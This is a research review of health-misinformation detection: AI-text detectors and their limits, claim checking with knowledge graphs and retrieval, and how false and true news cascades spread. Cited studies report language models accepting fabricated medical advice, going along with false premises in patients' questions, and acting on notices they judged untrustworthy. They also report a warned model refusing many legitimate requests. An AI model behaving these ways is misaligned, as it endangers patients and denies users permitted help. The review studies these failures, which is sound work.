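In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested predictability detectors on encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews, along with machine-written passages from two small open-weight models. They set a separate threshold for each passage length so that the detectors would wrongly flag about 5% of human-written passages. The table shows the share of machine-written passages the detectors caught.

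| Length in tokens | Binoculars | Average log-probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At 10 tokens, the simpler detector was less likely to flag a machine-written passage than a human-written one. At 30 tokens, even Binoculars missed more than four fifths of the machine-written passages. The fake posts in Constraint average 22 words, which is very roughly 30 tokens.

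An average over a few words varies a lot by chance. To catch 80% of machine-written passages while wrongly flagging 5% of human-written ones, a detector needs about this many tokens:

n = (1/ρ) × ((1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token scores for human and machine text, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, allows for neighbouring tokens being related. Halving the gap between the averages quadruples the number of tokens needed. Janga and Zhan estimate that the simpler detector needs about 1,100 tokens.

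A threshold that works on long texts can fail badly on short ones. Researchers set Binoculars' threshold on 200-token passages, and when they applied it to 10-token passages, it flagged 29% of the human-written ones as machine-written. They recommend that a detector return no verdict at lengths where it detects too little machine-written text.

### Edited text and non-native writers

Trained classifiers can have very low false-alarm rates. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial classifier, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as machine-written. The free version of Pangram did worse. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. It caught 72% of fully machine-written English texts and 36% of those in other languages.

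Detectors disagree most about texts with mixed authorship. On 258 English texts that people had written together with language models, the free Pangram model flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but false alarms became much more common when "mixed" labels counted too. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors perform poorly when authorship alternates often or people have edited the machine's sentences.

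The best-known evidence of unfairness to non-native writers comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by Chinese students, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, and detectors often flag predictable text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that the detectors flagged fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT improved the essays' vocabulary.

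This bias is not universal. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose grammatical errors made their text less predictable. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites Turnitin, which sells a detector, as reporting a significant gap only in texts under 300 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, so the bias could still affect them even if Turnitin is right.

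Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% (Binoculars) and 100% (a detector based on word ranks) of the manuscripts as machine-written. The test included no machine-written text, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a detector can recognize it. Professional human editing raised the false-alarm rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable the wording is, from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. A public health agency that hires an editor could therefore make its leaflets more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector.

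General-purpose chatbots are no substitute, since GPT-4o recognised few of the machine-written health articles in the dataset by Zhang and colleagues.

### Does machine-written mean probably false?

Dolezal and colleagues sampled newly published websites in each of 33 months up to May 2025. By the end, a commercial detector classed about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). This does not support treating machine-written text as probably false. But the study compared months rather than individual pages and covered every subject, so it cannot rule out that machine-written health pages differ in accuracy from human-written ones.

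Machine-written health text has many honest uses. In *Readability analysis of breast cancer resources shared on X*, ChatGPT rewrote five patient articles and lowered their average reading level from grade 12.6 to 6.6. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, note that health agencies can use such models to adapt advice to different languages and audiences. A rule that treated all machine-written text as false would also cast suspicion on about one in nine recent publications in *JAMA Network Open*.

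Suppose a platform tries to find misinformation by running an AI-text detector on 10,000 health posts, 2,500 of them written with AI. Of the AI-assisted posts, 10% are false, compared with 5% of the others. The detector flags 80% of the AI-assisted posts and 4% of the rest.

| Posts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-assisted, false | 250 | 200 |
| AI-assisted, true | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| Human-written, false | 375 | 15 |
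| Human-written, true | 7,125 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,300 |

Only 215 of the 2,300 flagged posts are false, a precision of 9%. The detector also misses 410 of the 625 false posts. A perfect authorship detector would hardly help, because it would flag all 2,500 AI-assisted posts, of which 10% are false, and still miss every false post that a person wrote. More than half of the AI-assisted posts would have to be false for most of its flags to be correct.

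### What authorship can reveal

Detecting machine authorship is more useful for finding mass-produced text. DeVerna and colleagues warn that sellers of unproven remedies and state-backed groups can now flood platforms with targeted health messages very cheaply. A group of AI agents can also make one claim appear to come from many independent people. Machine-written text can be an early reason to check accounts for other signs of automation in their behaviour.

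Many flagged articles on a site are better evidence of machine writing than one. If a detector wrongly flags 4% of human-written articles, a site with 50 such articles should get about two flags, and 30 would be very hard to explain by chance. But that calculation assumes independent errors, and Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster within sites, possibly because of page templates. Running the detector on the site's pages from before 2022, if it has any, would help to reveal such clustering.

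Some machine-written articles can be recognized by leftover chatbot phrases, such as "as an AI language model". Hanley and Durumeric searched for phrases like this and found them in 570 articles on 280 sites. Some of these were probably news stories quoting ChatGPT, but in a health article that isn't about AI, such a phrase suggests that nobody read the text before publishing it.

Authorship can also affect whether a claim about the author is credible. If a post says "I'm a nurse, and this tea shrank my tumour", evidence that an automated system invented the nurse undermines the testimony. A real nurse asking a model to polish the wording would not do so, but a text detector cannot distinguish the two cases.

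Readers seldom notice when a machine wrote a text. In the randomised study *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, only 25 of 344 people given AI-generated or AI-simplified material identified it as such. DeVerna and colleagues want platforms to detect, watermark and label synthetic health content, and note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form. Labels would tell readers how a text was made, but readers who assume that machine-written text is false might reject sound advice.

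## Can a detector check a claim against medical evidence?

A claim checker compares a health claim with medical evidence, because neither the claim's wording nor its authorship shows whether it is true. This works fairly well when published studies have settled the matter. In tests from August 2026, the best system gave the right verdict on 90% of claims drawn from scientific papers and 77% of general health claims. Those tests left out claims for which the evidence is missing or conflicting, as it often is for a new disease.

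### From a post to a verdict

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes posts, "Threw out my metformin! This herbal supplement works better." Metformin is a standard diabetes drug, and *DETERRENT* (Cui, Seo and colleagues, 2020) quotes a false article that makes a similar claim. The table applies the four steps of claim checking to the post, using an invented trial.

| Step | Result for this post | Possible error |
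|---|---|---|
| Find the checkable claim | "The supplement controls type 2 diabetes better than metformin" | The program drops the comparison and checks only whether the supplement helps |
| Retrieve evidence | A trial of a herbal extract in patients with type 2 diabetes | The post doesn't name the supplement, so the trial may concern a different plant |
| Judge the evidence | Patients on metformin plus the extract did better than patients on metformin alone, which doesn't settle the claim | The program counts the trial as support, although nobody in it stopped taking metformin |
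| Give a verdict with reasons | "Not enough information: no trial tested the supplement as a replacement" | The program treats missing evidence as refutation, or cites a paper that doesn't exist |

The error in judging the trial is easy to miss because the patients and the outcome match the claim and only the comparison is wrong. The chance of an error also grows with each step. If each of the four steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

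### DETERRENT and medical knowledge graphs

Chen and colleagues distinguish two forms of medical knowledge that detectors use: text, such as research papers, and knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (metformin, heals, diabetes). DETERRENT, the detector that Cui and colleagues built, uses a graph called KnowLife, with about 25,000 medical terms and 591,000 triples. It works as follows:

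1. The program links each article to the medical terms it contains. The article about the supplement gets links to "herbal supplement", "metformin" and "diabetes".
2. A graph neural network represents every article and term as a list of numbers, h, and updates each list from its neighbours:

   new hᵢ = f(Σ αᵢⱼ Wᵣ hⱼ)

Here hⱼ belongs to a neighbour, Wᵣ is the set of learned weights for the type of relation, such as "heals" or "causes", and f is a fixed function.
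3. The attention weight αᵢⱼ determines how much each neighbour counts. The network gives each neighbour a score s and converts the scores into shares, αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. Three rounds of updates let information travel along chains, such as from diabetes to kidney disease to oedema (swelling).
5. A second network reads the article's words. The article's numbers from the graph help set each word's weight, and a classifier turns the weighted words into a score.

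The graph also contains negative relations, such as "does not heal", because neighbours in the graph can suggest false conclusions. For example, calcitriol and Actonel both treat calcium deficiency, and calcitriol also relieves hypocalcaemia (low blood calcium), so the network might infer that Actonel does too unless a negative relation records that Actonel does not. During training, the program calculates a match score m for a true pair and a negative pair, and adds a penalty of −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(m_true − m_negative)))). The penalty is 0.31 if the true pair scores one point higher than the negative pair and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

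Cui and colleagues tested DETERRENT on 2,269 diabetes articles and 6,099 cancer articles, about a quarter of them false. The table shows F1 for the false class.

| Method | Evidence used | Diabetes | Cancer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KG-Miner | Graph | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CSI, without user comments | Text | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| dEFEND, without user comments | Text | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| DETERRENT, without special treatment of negative relations | Text and graph | 0.81 | 0.91 |
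| DETERRENT | Text and graph | 0.85 | 0.93 |

DETERRENT beat the best text-only method by 6 points on diabetes and 13 on cancer. On diabetes, it caught 85% of the false articles, compared with 66% for dEFEND, but its precision was lower (84% against 98%). It is unclear how much of the gain came from the graph, because Cui and colleagues did not publish scores for their text network without it. They also didn't compare DETERRENT with BERT. All the true articles came from seven reputable outlets and the false ones from hoax-tracking services, so DETERRENT could be telling them apart by their medical terms without checking the claims if, for example, hoaxes mention supplements more often.

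DETERRENT uses the graph only to change the weights of words in its score, and never tests whether an article's claim agrees with a triple. Its explanation for a false article about chaste tree berry as a diabetes cure includes the triple (insulin, does not heal, diabetes), which is irrelevant to the berry. KG-Miner does compare statements with the graph, but it did worse than the best text-only methods, partly because the software that extracts triples handles long sentences poorly. A triple also cannot include a dose, a type of patient or a comparison such as "better than metformin".

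### Giving a language model papers to read

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before the model answers. The simplest version turns the claim into a list of numbers, a, and each passage into another list, b. These lists are called embeddings. The program selects the passages with the highest similarity to the claim, (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

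In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) describe BioCheck Agent, a model that writes its own queries for PubMed, a database of medical papers. It joins search terms with AND or OR, searches up to five times and reads up to five abstracts per search. It then writes a report that quotes papers supporting and refuting the claim, weighs them and gives a verdict.

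They tested several systems on two datasets. SciFact contains claims that experts wrote from research papers, and HealthFC contains health questions that fact-checkers had answered. GPT-5.2 turned the HealthFC questions into statements. The published percentages imply 191 and 327 test claims. Each cell below gives accuracy, then precision, averaged over "supported" and "refuted" verdicts.

| System | SciFact | HealthFC |
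|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, claim alone | 66% / 84% | 61% / 84% |
| GPT-5.2, embedding search of PubMed | 79% / 96% | 54% / 83% |
| GPT-5.2, Google search | 83% / 86% | 74% / 73% |
| GPT-5.2, BioCheck Agent | 81% / 89% | 72% / 75% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, claim alone | 59% / 72% | 50% / 65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BioCheck Agent | 80% / 89% | 70% / 75% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BioCheck Agent after training | 90% / 91% | 77% / 80% |

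On SciFact, retrieval raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 12 to 16 points. SciFact favours retrieval because its claims come from papers in the database that most of the systems searched.

The HealthFC results are harder to interpret because every test claim was either supported or refuted, so "not enough information" counted as an error. Embedding search lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy but hardly changed its precision, which suggests that the passages were unhelpful and the model more often gave no verdict. GPT-5.2 alone got 199 claims right and about 37 wrong, and gave no verdict on about 90. With Google search, it got 242 right and up to 85 wrong. Google search mostly replaced abstentions with verdicts, and up to about half of the additional verdicts were wrong. A platform that removes posts based on a verdict might prefer GPT-5.2 without Google, which is more cautious.

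Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it for correct verdicts, combined search terms and relevant evidence. It lost points for citing papers it had not retrieved or misquoting abstracts. After training, it outperformed GPT-5.2 when both used the same search tool. But every training claim was either supported or refuted, so the model never earned a reward for concluding that the evidence was insufficient.

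### Does checking evidence protect against changes of style?

In principle, a detector should be able to check a claim against medical evidence however the claim is written. The first step should extract the same sentence about the supplement from a post in capitals, a calm news report or ChatGPT's prose, and the trials to compare it with are the same in each case. A checker that compares claims with papers also has less opportunity to learn one publisher's house style.

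Experimental support is limited. DETERRENT's F1 fell only slightly when it read just article titles, while text-only methods did poorly on short texts. This shows some resistance to shortening but doesn't test resistance to rewriting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that the way users framed a question still affected how models with retrieved documents handled health misinformation, as did the mix of documents. The models were more robust on COVID-19 than on other health topics.

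In a much larger experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested models without retrieval. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

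In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports results for 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, although Mount Sinai's release mentions nine models and over a million prompts. With neutral wording, the models accepted 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit and 46.1% of those in discharge notes. GPT-4o was the most robust, accepting 10.6% overall, while some models accepted more than 60%. Models trained specifically for medicine were not consistently safer.

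Style does not fully explain the gap between Reddit and the hospital notes, because common myths have probably been debunked many times in the models' training data, unlike a recommendation that researchers had just made up. The tests that changed only the framing of a claim are better evidence of the effect of wording. Adding that many people believed a claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average, while adding that a senior clinician confirmed it raised acceptance. A model's medical knowledge therefore does not make its verdict independent of wording. It is unclear whether retrieval would help, because none of these studies restyled the same claims and compared a retrieval system with a wording-based classifier.

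### Missing, disputed and incomplete evidence

Medical papers cannot confirm or refute a rumour about a new outbreak. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 video alleging that an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever had killed a student in Kogi State, Nigeria. The state's health commissioner settled the matter by announcing that the patient had tested negative for Lassa fever. A checker would have needed that announcement or up-to-date local outbreak reports.

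Bukar and colleagues planned to search such reports, but the version they tested had only five general disease summaries. It put all 14 test claims in the same class, with or without the summaries. This shows that retrieval is useless without relevant documents, but not how well it would work with a fuller collection.

When no evidence exists yet, "not enough information" is the right answer. HealthFC uses that label for both missing and conflicting evidence, but Wang and colleagues excluded those claims from their main tests. Their training reward for evidence also does little to measure the evidence's quality. It multiplies the average confidence that the abstracts support a verdict by 1 − e^(−N), where N is the number of papers. This factor is 0.63 for one paper and 0.95 for three, and the formula does not account for the number of patients in each study.

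Guidance can also change after a developer builds a graph or trains a model. DETERRENT does not use an article's publication date. KESHEM, a later detector for short health texts, uses several graphs that are updated over time. DeVerna and colleagues warn that language models present outdated advice in the same confident tone as settled knowledge, and that their summaries can hide disagreement between sources. A checker should therefore record the dates of both the claim and the evidence.

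Claims that mislead by omission are a different problem, because the evidence may support every word. A search would confirm that a pill "halves your risk" even if the risk was already tiny. Many people blamed tiger-nut drinks for a 2024 cholera outbreak in Lagos, but the more likely link was contaminated water used to prepare them. A system that can answer only "supported" or "refuted" has no good label for such claims. Papanikou and colleagues note that the fact-checking site PolitiFact uses "Half True" for statements that leave out key details.

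Even when good evidence exists, the program may not find it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), only 22% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and nearly a third of queries retrieved no relevant passages. The models' answers were less factual with standard retrieval than with no retrieval. Better retrieval and selection of evidence helped, but models that already did well without retrieval generally gained less from it.

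### Accepting a false premise

Many health questions rest on a false claim. For example, "How much of this supplement should I take instead of metformin?" assumes that the supplement can replace the drug, but a checker that looks only for statements would miss that claim.

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum in which clinicians had corrected a false or unsafe assumption before giving advice. They tested five models on 100 of these questions. GPT-5 pointed out at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers, but 73% of its answers still provided what the patient had asked for, so at least 61 of the 100 did both. In a similar example, a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warns her about infection and then explains how to approach the removal.

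Retrieved medical text helped GPT-5 only partly. The share of its answers that went along with the premise fell from 73% to 67%, but the share that corrected a false assumption also fell, from 88% to 75%. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the false assumptions, it addressed them every time but still went along with the premise in 60% of its answers. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) also found that models comply with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

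A newer study, *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested both how models judge claims and whether they act on false ones. Three models rated the credibility of news items on a seven-point scale. False health claims averaged 2.8 to 3.8 and credible health news 5.1 to 5.9, so the models could tell them apart reasonably well. In a separate test, five models received false notices about payments, passwords and logistics, along with requests to act on them. They carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Warning Gemini 3.6 Flash about misinformation reduced its harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced the share of legitimate requests it completed from 89% to 48%.

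## Does false health information spread differently from true information?

On Twitter between 2006 and 2017, false news tended to reach more people than true news, and sooner. Researchers also reported other differences, such as longer chains of resharing, but most of these almost disappear in comparisons of true and false cascades of the same size. There is less evidence on health information, and it is partly contradictory. It comes mainly from the 2016 Zika epidemic and COVID-19.

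### Measuring a cascade

Suppose the thistle-root post has reached five accounts, the herb seller's and four others. The cascade's size is the number of accounts in it, here five. Its depth is the number of reshares in the longest chain from the original post, and its maximum breadth is the largest number of accounts at any one level. Speed usually means the time a cascade takes to reach a given size or depth. Structural virality is the average distance, counted in reshares, between all pairs of accounts, of which there are ten here.

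| How the post reached the four others | Depth | Maximum breadth | Distances between pairs | Structural virality |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| All four reshared it from the seller | 1 | 4 | 4 × 1, 6 × 2 | 16/10 = 1.6 |
| Two reshared it from the seller, and two more from one of those | 2 | 2 | 4 × 1, 4 × 2, 2 × 3 | 18/10 = 1.8 |
| Each reshared it from the one before | 4 | 1 | 4 × 1, 3 × 2, 2 × 3, 1 × 4 | 20/10 = 2.0 |

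A low structural virality indicates a single broadcast, and a high one indicates that the post passed from account to account many times. With n accounts, a pure broadcast has a structural virality of 2 − 2/n, which is always below 2, and a pure chain has (n + 1)/3, which is 33.7 for 100 accounts. A large cascade can be deeper, broader and more viral than a small one, so these measures are not independent of size.

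Definitions vary between studies. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* (Liang, Fung and colleagues, 2019) counts retweets instead of accounts and also reports the share of retweets that came directly from the original tweet. In its example, that share is 50%, or four of eight retweets.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known comparison is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, identified the tweet each reply answered, and collected all of that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some three million people. The six sites agreed on 95% to 98% of their verdicts.

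Vosoughi and colleagues found that true news took about six times as long as false news to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to form a chain of 10 retweets. Retweet cascades of true news rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Large audiences did not explain the gap, because the accounts that spread false news had fewer followers on average. Users were 70% more likely to retweet false news than true news, even after the researchers controlled for the original author's followers, activity, account age and verified status.

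Fact-checkers may choose unusual rumours, so the researchers also had three students label 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered. The results were nearly identical. Removing automated accounts did not change the main findings either.

It is less certain how far this applies to health, which was not one of the seven main categories, although science was. Politics was the largest category, with about 45,000 cascades, and false political news spread further than any other kind. But false news spread further than true news in every category, so there is no particular reason to expect health to be an exception.

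### Comparing cascades of the same size

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data. They matched each true cascade with a random false one of the same size and discarded any without a match, according to Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper. After matching, the differences between true and false cascades in depth, breadth, structural virality and speed almost disappeared.

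Even the sixfold difference in speed seems to come largely from differences in cascade size. A cascade that eventually reaches 50,000 people is likely to pass 1,500 early, whereas one that stops at 1,600 may pass it near the end.

When Juul and Ugander applied matching to cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, the differences in shape remained, so matching does not always remove such differences. They conclude that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness, meaning how readily a post passes from one person to the next.

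A simple epidemic model shows how infectiousness can change the size of cascades without changing their shape. At each step, one active sharer either recruits another person or drops out. If R is the average number of people each sharer recruits, and the supply of new people is unlimited, the next event is a recruitment with probability p = R / (1 + R). As Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, points out, every cascade of a given size needs the same number of recruitments and dropouts. For five accounts, that is four recruitments and five dropouts, so the probability of any particular history is proportional to

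p⁴ × (1 − p)⁵

whether the accounts form a star or a chain. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.8 makes each such history 1.27 times as likely. For a cascade of 50 accounts the factor is roughly 145. Large cascades become much more common, but stars and chains of the same size gain equally.

This leaves a detector with size and infectiousness as signals. Size is a poor guide by itself, because an accurate vaccine announcement from a celebrity can also travel far. Infectiousness is closer to what distinguishes false news, but estimating it requires knowing how many people saw a post and did not share it. The shape of the cascade adds little. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander notes that warning users about posts that have passed through long chains of shares would slow true and false news equally.

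True and false rumours may still differ in finer ways. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed individual retweets instead of whole cascades. Their findings on how sharing changes over a rumour's lifetime, and as more people join in, held after they controlled for cascade size. In their model, falsehood was associated with a slightly longer delay between a tweet and its retweet, contrary to the headline claim that falsehood spreads faster.

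### How researchers reconstruct the trees

Twitter's data link every retweet to the original author, even if the user saw the post through someone else's retweet, so researchers who want to measure depth or structural virality have to infer who got the post from whom.

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, tested how much the inference matters. Their method gives each earlier sharer a probability of being the source:

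probability = γ × share of followers + (1 − γ) × share of recency

Suppose the herb seller has 900 followers and a customer with 100 followers reshares his post. A third account reshares it 100 seconds after the seller's post and 10 seconds after the customer's. The seller has 90% of the two accounts' combined followers. If the recency score falls with the square of the delay, his post gets 1% of the combined recency score. If γ, the weight given to followers, is 0.75, there is a 68% chance that the third account got the post from the seller, which would make the cascade a star. If γ is 0.25, the chance is 23%, and a chain from seller to customer to third account is more likely.

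The researchers applied nine versions of this method to the cascades of Vosoughi and colleagues and compared the results with the original trees. For cascades of about 100 accounts or more, fewer than a fifth of the links found in either of two reconstructions were in both. Of 135 comparisons of depth, breadth and structural virality, 122 showed significant differences between methods. No one can tell which method is right, because the true paths are unknown.

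Size and the time taken to reach a given size do not depend on these guesses, so findings about them are more reliable than findings about depth or structural virality.

### Zika in 2016

The most detailed comparison on a health topic is *Contrasting Misinformation and Real-Information Dissemination Network Structures on Social Media*, by Safarnejad, Xu and colleagues (2020). From 3.7 million English tweets and retweets about Zika, they took the 5,000 most retweeted tweets and checked them against medical papers, health agencies' reports and fact-checking sites. They identified 400 tweets with misinformation. One tweet they class as misinformation, posted by *The Economist* in December 2016, described Zika as harmless to adults, although researchers had already established its link to Guillain–Barré syndrome.

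The researchers could reconstruct the cascades of only 266 of the 400 tweets. Some of the others lacked data because Twitter had removed the tweet or banned an account, so the missing third may include some of the worst cases. The comparison group was 458 accurate tweets.

The two groups differed significantly on all nine measures: reach, size, density, structural virality, diameter (the distance between the two accounts furthest apart), the Wiener index (the sum of the distances between all pairs of accounts), modularity (how strongly the network splits into clusters) and two scores for the most important account. Several of these measure nearly the same thing, so they are not nine independent findings.

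The matching is the main weakness. Safarnejad and colleagues chose comparison tweets with similar dates and similar numbers of retweets, but deliberately did not pair them one to one. Judging by the medians they report, the groups appear to have been far from equal in size.

| Median | Misinformation | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size | 263 | 141 |
| Diameter | 15 | 5 |
| Structural virality | 6.49 | 2.62 |

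More than half of the misinformation networks had more than 178 accounts, compared with about a quarter of the other networks. Either the matching was loose or the reconstruction lost more retweets in one group. The reconstruction certainly lost some retweets, because the smallest networks contain a single account, although tweets in the top 5,000 had around 50 retweets or more. The paper also says that the misinformation networks were smaller, which its table contradicts.

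Size alone would probably not explain the difference in structural virality if Zika tweets behaved like posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that median structural virality on Weibo rises only from 1.97 to 2.26 as cascades grow towards 3,000 accounts. But the Zika trees were also inferred from follower lists and timing, so the gap might partly reflect the method. Reanalysing the data with pairs of equal size would help to settle this, though it would still cover only heavily retweeted tweets.

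The timing results depend less on reconstruction. The table shows the average time a tweet took to collect a given share of its final retweets.

| Share of final retweets | Misinformation | Comparison |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5.6 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 75% | 15.3 hours | 15.0 hours |
| 90% | 43 hours | 30 hours |
| 100% | 24 days | 16 days |

Misinformation started faster than true information and lasted longer. Safarnejad and colleagues suggest that some people may have retweeted it to keep it visible. In about 30% of the misinformation cascades, at least one account retweeted the same tweet more than once, compared with under 10% of the true-information cascades.

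### COVID-19 and contrary results

*A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) covers false, true and imprecise content from Chile's mass protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. False content reached a given size in two hours, compared with six for true content. False and true content differed significantly in final size (p of about 0.01), but the differences in depth (p = 0.08) and breadth (p = 0.06) were not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level. This is roughly what we would expect from Juul and Ugander's findings, although the samples appear to be small and mix health with politics.

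Most COVID-19 misinformation did not travel far. *Understanding How and by Whom COVID-19 Misinformation is Spread on Social Media* analyzed 2,437 misleading posts and found that the average cascade had a depth of 1.5 and about 20 users, while the largest had 7,604 users. It included no true posts for comparison. *Exploring Spillover Effects for COVID-19 Cascade Prediction* covered both true and false tweets about the pandemic, and its cascades averaged 4.3 users even after it excluded those with fewer than three. An average depth of 1.5 therefore does not indicate whether posts are true or false.

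The clearest contrary results come from studies of topics other than COVID-19. Vosoughi and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones and their sharing cascades were almost equally deep. They consider it inconclusive because it was small and predates much of the growth in false news. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) reports that the average time between posts was longer in false cascades than in true ones.

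That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that false news spreads faster. A cascade that gains 1,000 shares in a day and then a few more over the next month reaches 1,000 people quickly but has a long average gap between shares. The Zika tweets had a similar pattern. So a detector that uses speed as a feature could learn opposite rules depending on how its developers define speed.

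### From a cascade to a score

The simplest propagation detector turns each cascade into a row of numbers, such as its size, depth, maximum breadth, structural virality and the minutes it took to reach 100 accounts, and feeds the rows to a standard classifier such as logistic regression or a random forest. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) lists most of these features and notes that one article can start several cascades, since many people may post it independently. To classify such an article, the detector has to combine the scores of its cascades. Developers should keep all the cascades of one rumour on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the detector may score well by recognising rumours from its training data.

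A row of summary numbers loses much of the tree. A propagation-tree kernel instead compares two whole trees and returns a number for their similarity. It works roughly as follows:

1. It compares a post in one tree with a post in the other. The similarity, s, is higher if the accounts are alike, the words overlap and the posts appeared at similar times after the original.
2. It multiplies s by (1 + m) for each pair of replies or reshares below those two posts, where m is the match score of that pair, calculated the same way.
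3. It adds up the match scores over the posts in the trees.

Suppose two trees each consist of a post and one reply. If the posts have a similarity of 0.5 and the replies 0.8, the replies' match score is 0.8 and the posts' is 0.5 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9, for a total of 1.7. If the replies' similarity were 0.1, the total would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.65. The total is high when similar people react in similar ways at similar times in both trees.

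A support vector machine then scores a new tree T by comparing it with the labelled trees T₁, T₂ and so on:

score = b + Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(T, Tᵢ)

Here K is the kernel's similarity, yᵢ is +1 for a false training item and −1 for a true one, and b and the weights aᵢ are learned in training. A tree that resembles the cascades of known falsehoods gets a high score. Because this kind of kernel also uses words and account details, a good result doesn't show that shape alone can reveal a falsehood. Graph neural networks, which learn what to compare, have since largely replaced these hand-made comparisons.

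### From group averages to a single post

With thousands of cascades, even a tiny difference between groups is statistically significant, but it may be of little use for classifying one post. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, which several of these studies report, makes it possible to estimate how little. It is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the shares of the two groups that lie above it. For a detector that flags every cascade above a threshold, this gap is its recall minus its false-alarm rate. So the best balanced accuracy it can reach with that one measure is

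(1 + D) / 2

where guessing gives 50%.

| Data | Measure | D | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vosoughi and colleagues, student-labelled rumours | Depth | 0.139 | 57% |
| The same | Size | 0.131 | 57% |
| The same | Structural virality | 0.066 | 53% |
| Weibo news | Structural virality | 0.159 | 58% |
| Chilean protests and COVID-19 | Size | 0.206 | 60% |

The Weibo figure comes from *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), which also gives individual examples of the overlap. A true item with 630 accounts and a false one with 600 both spread as almost pure broadcasts, with a structural virality of about 2. Another true item, with 102 accounts, had a structural virality of 7.1. Combining several measures could improve on these limits, but probably not by much where the measures mostly reflect size.

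The Zika groups were easier to separate. About three quarters of the misinformation networks had a diameter above 8, compared with about a quarter of the others, so using 8 as the threshold would give a balanced accuracy of around 75%. That estimate is based on the same tweets used to choose the threshold, with unequal group sizes and inferred trees, and accuracy might be much lower for a different outbreak.

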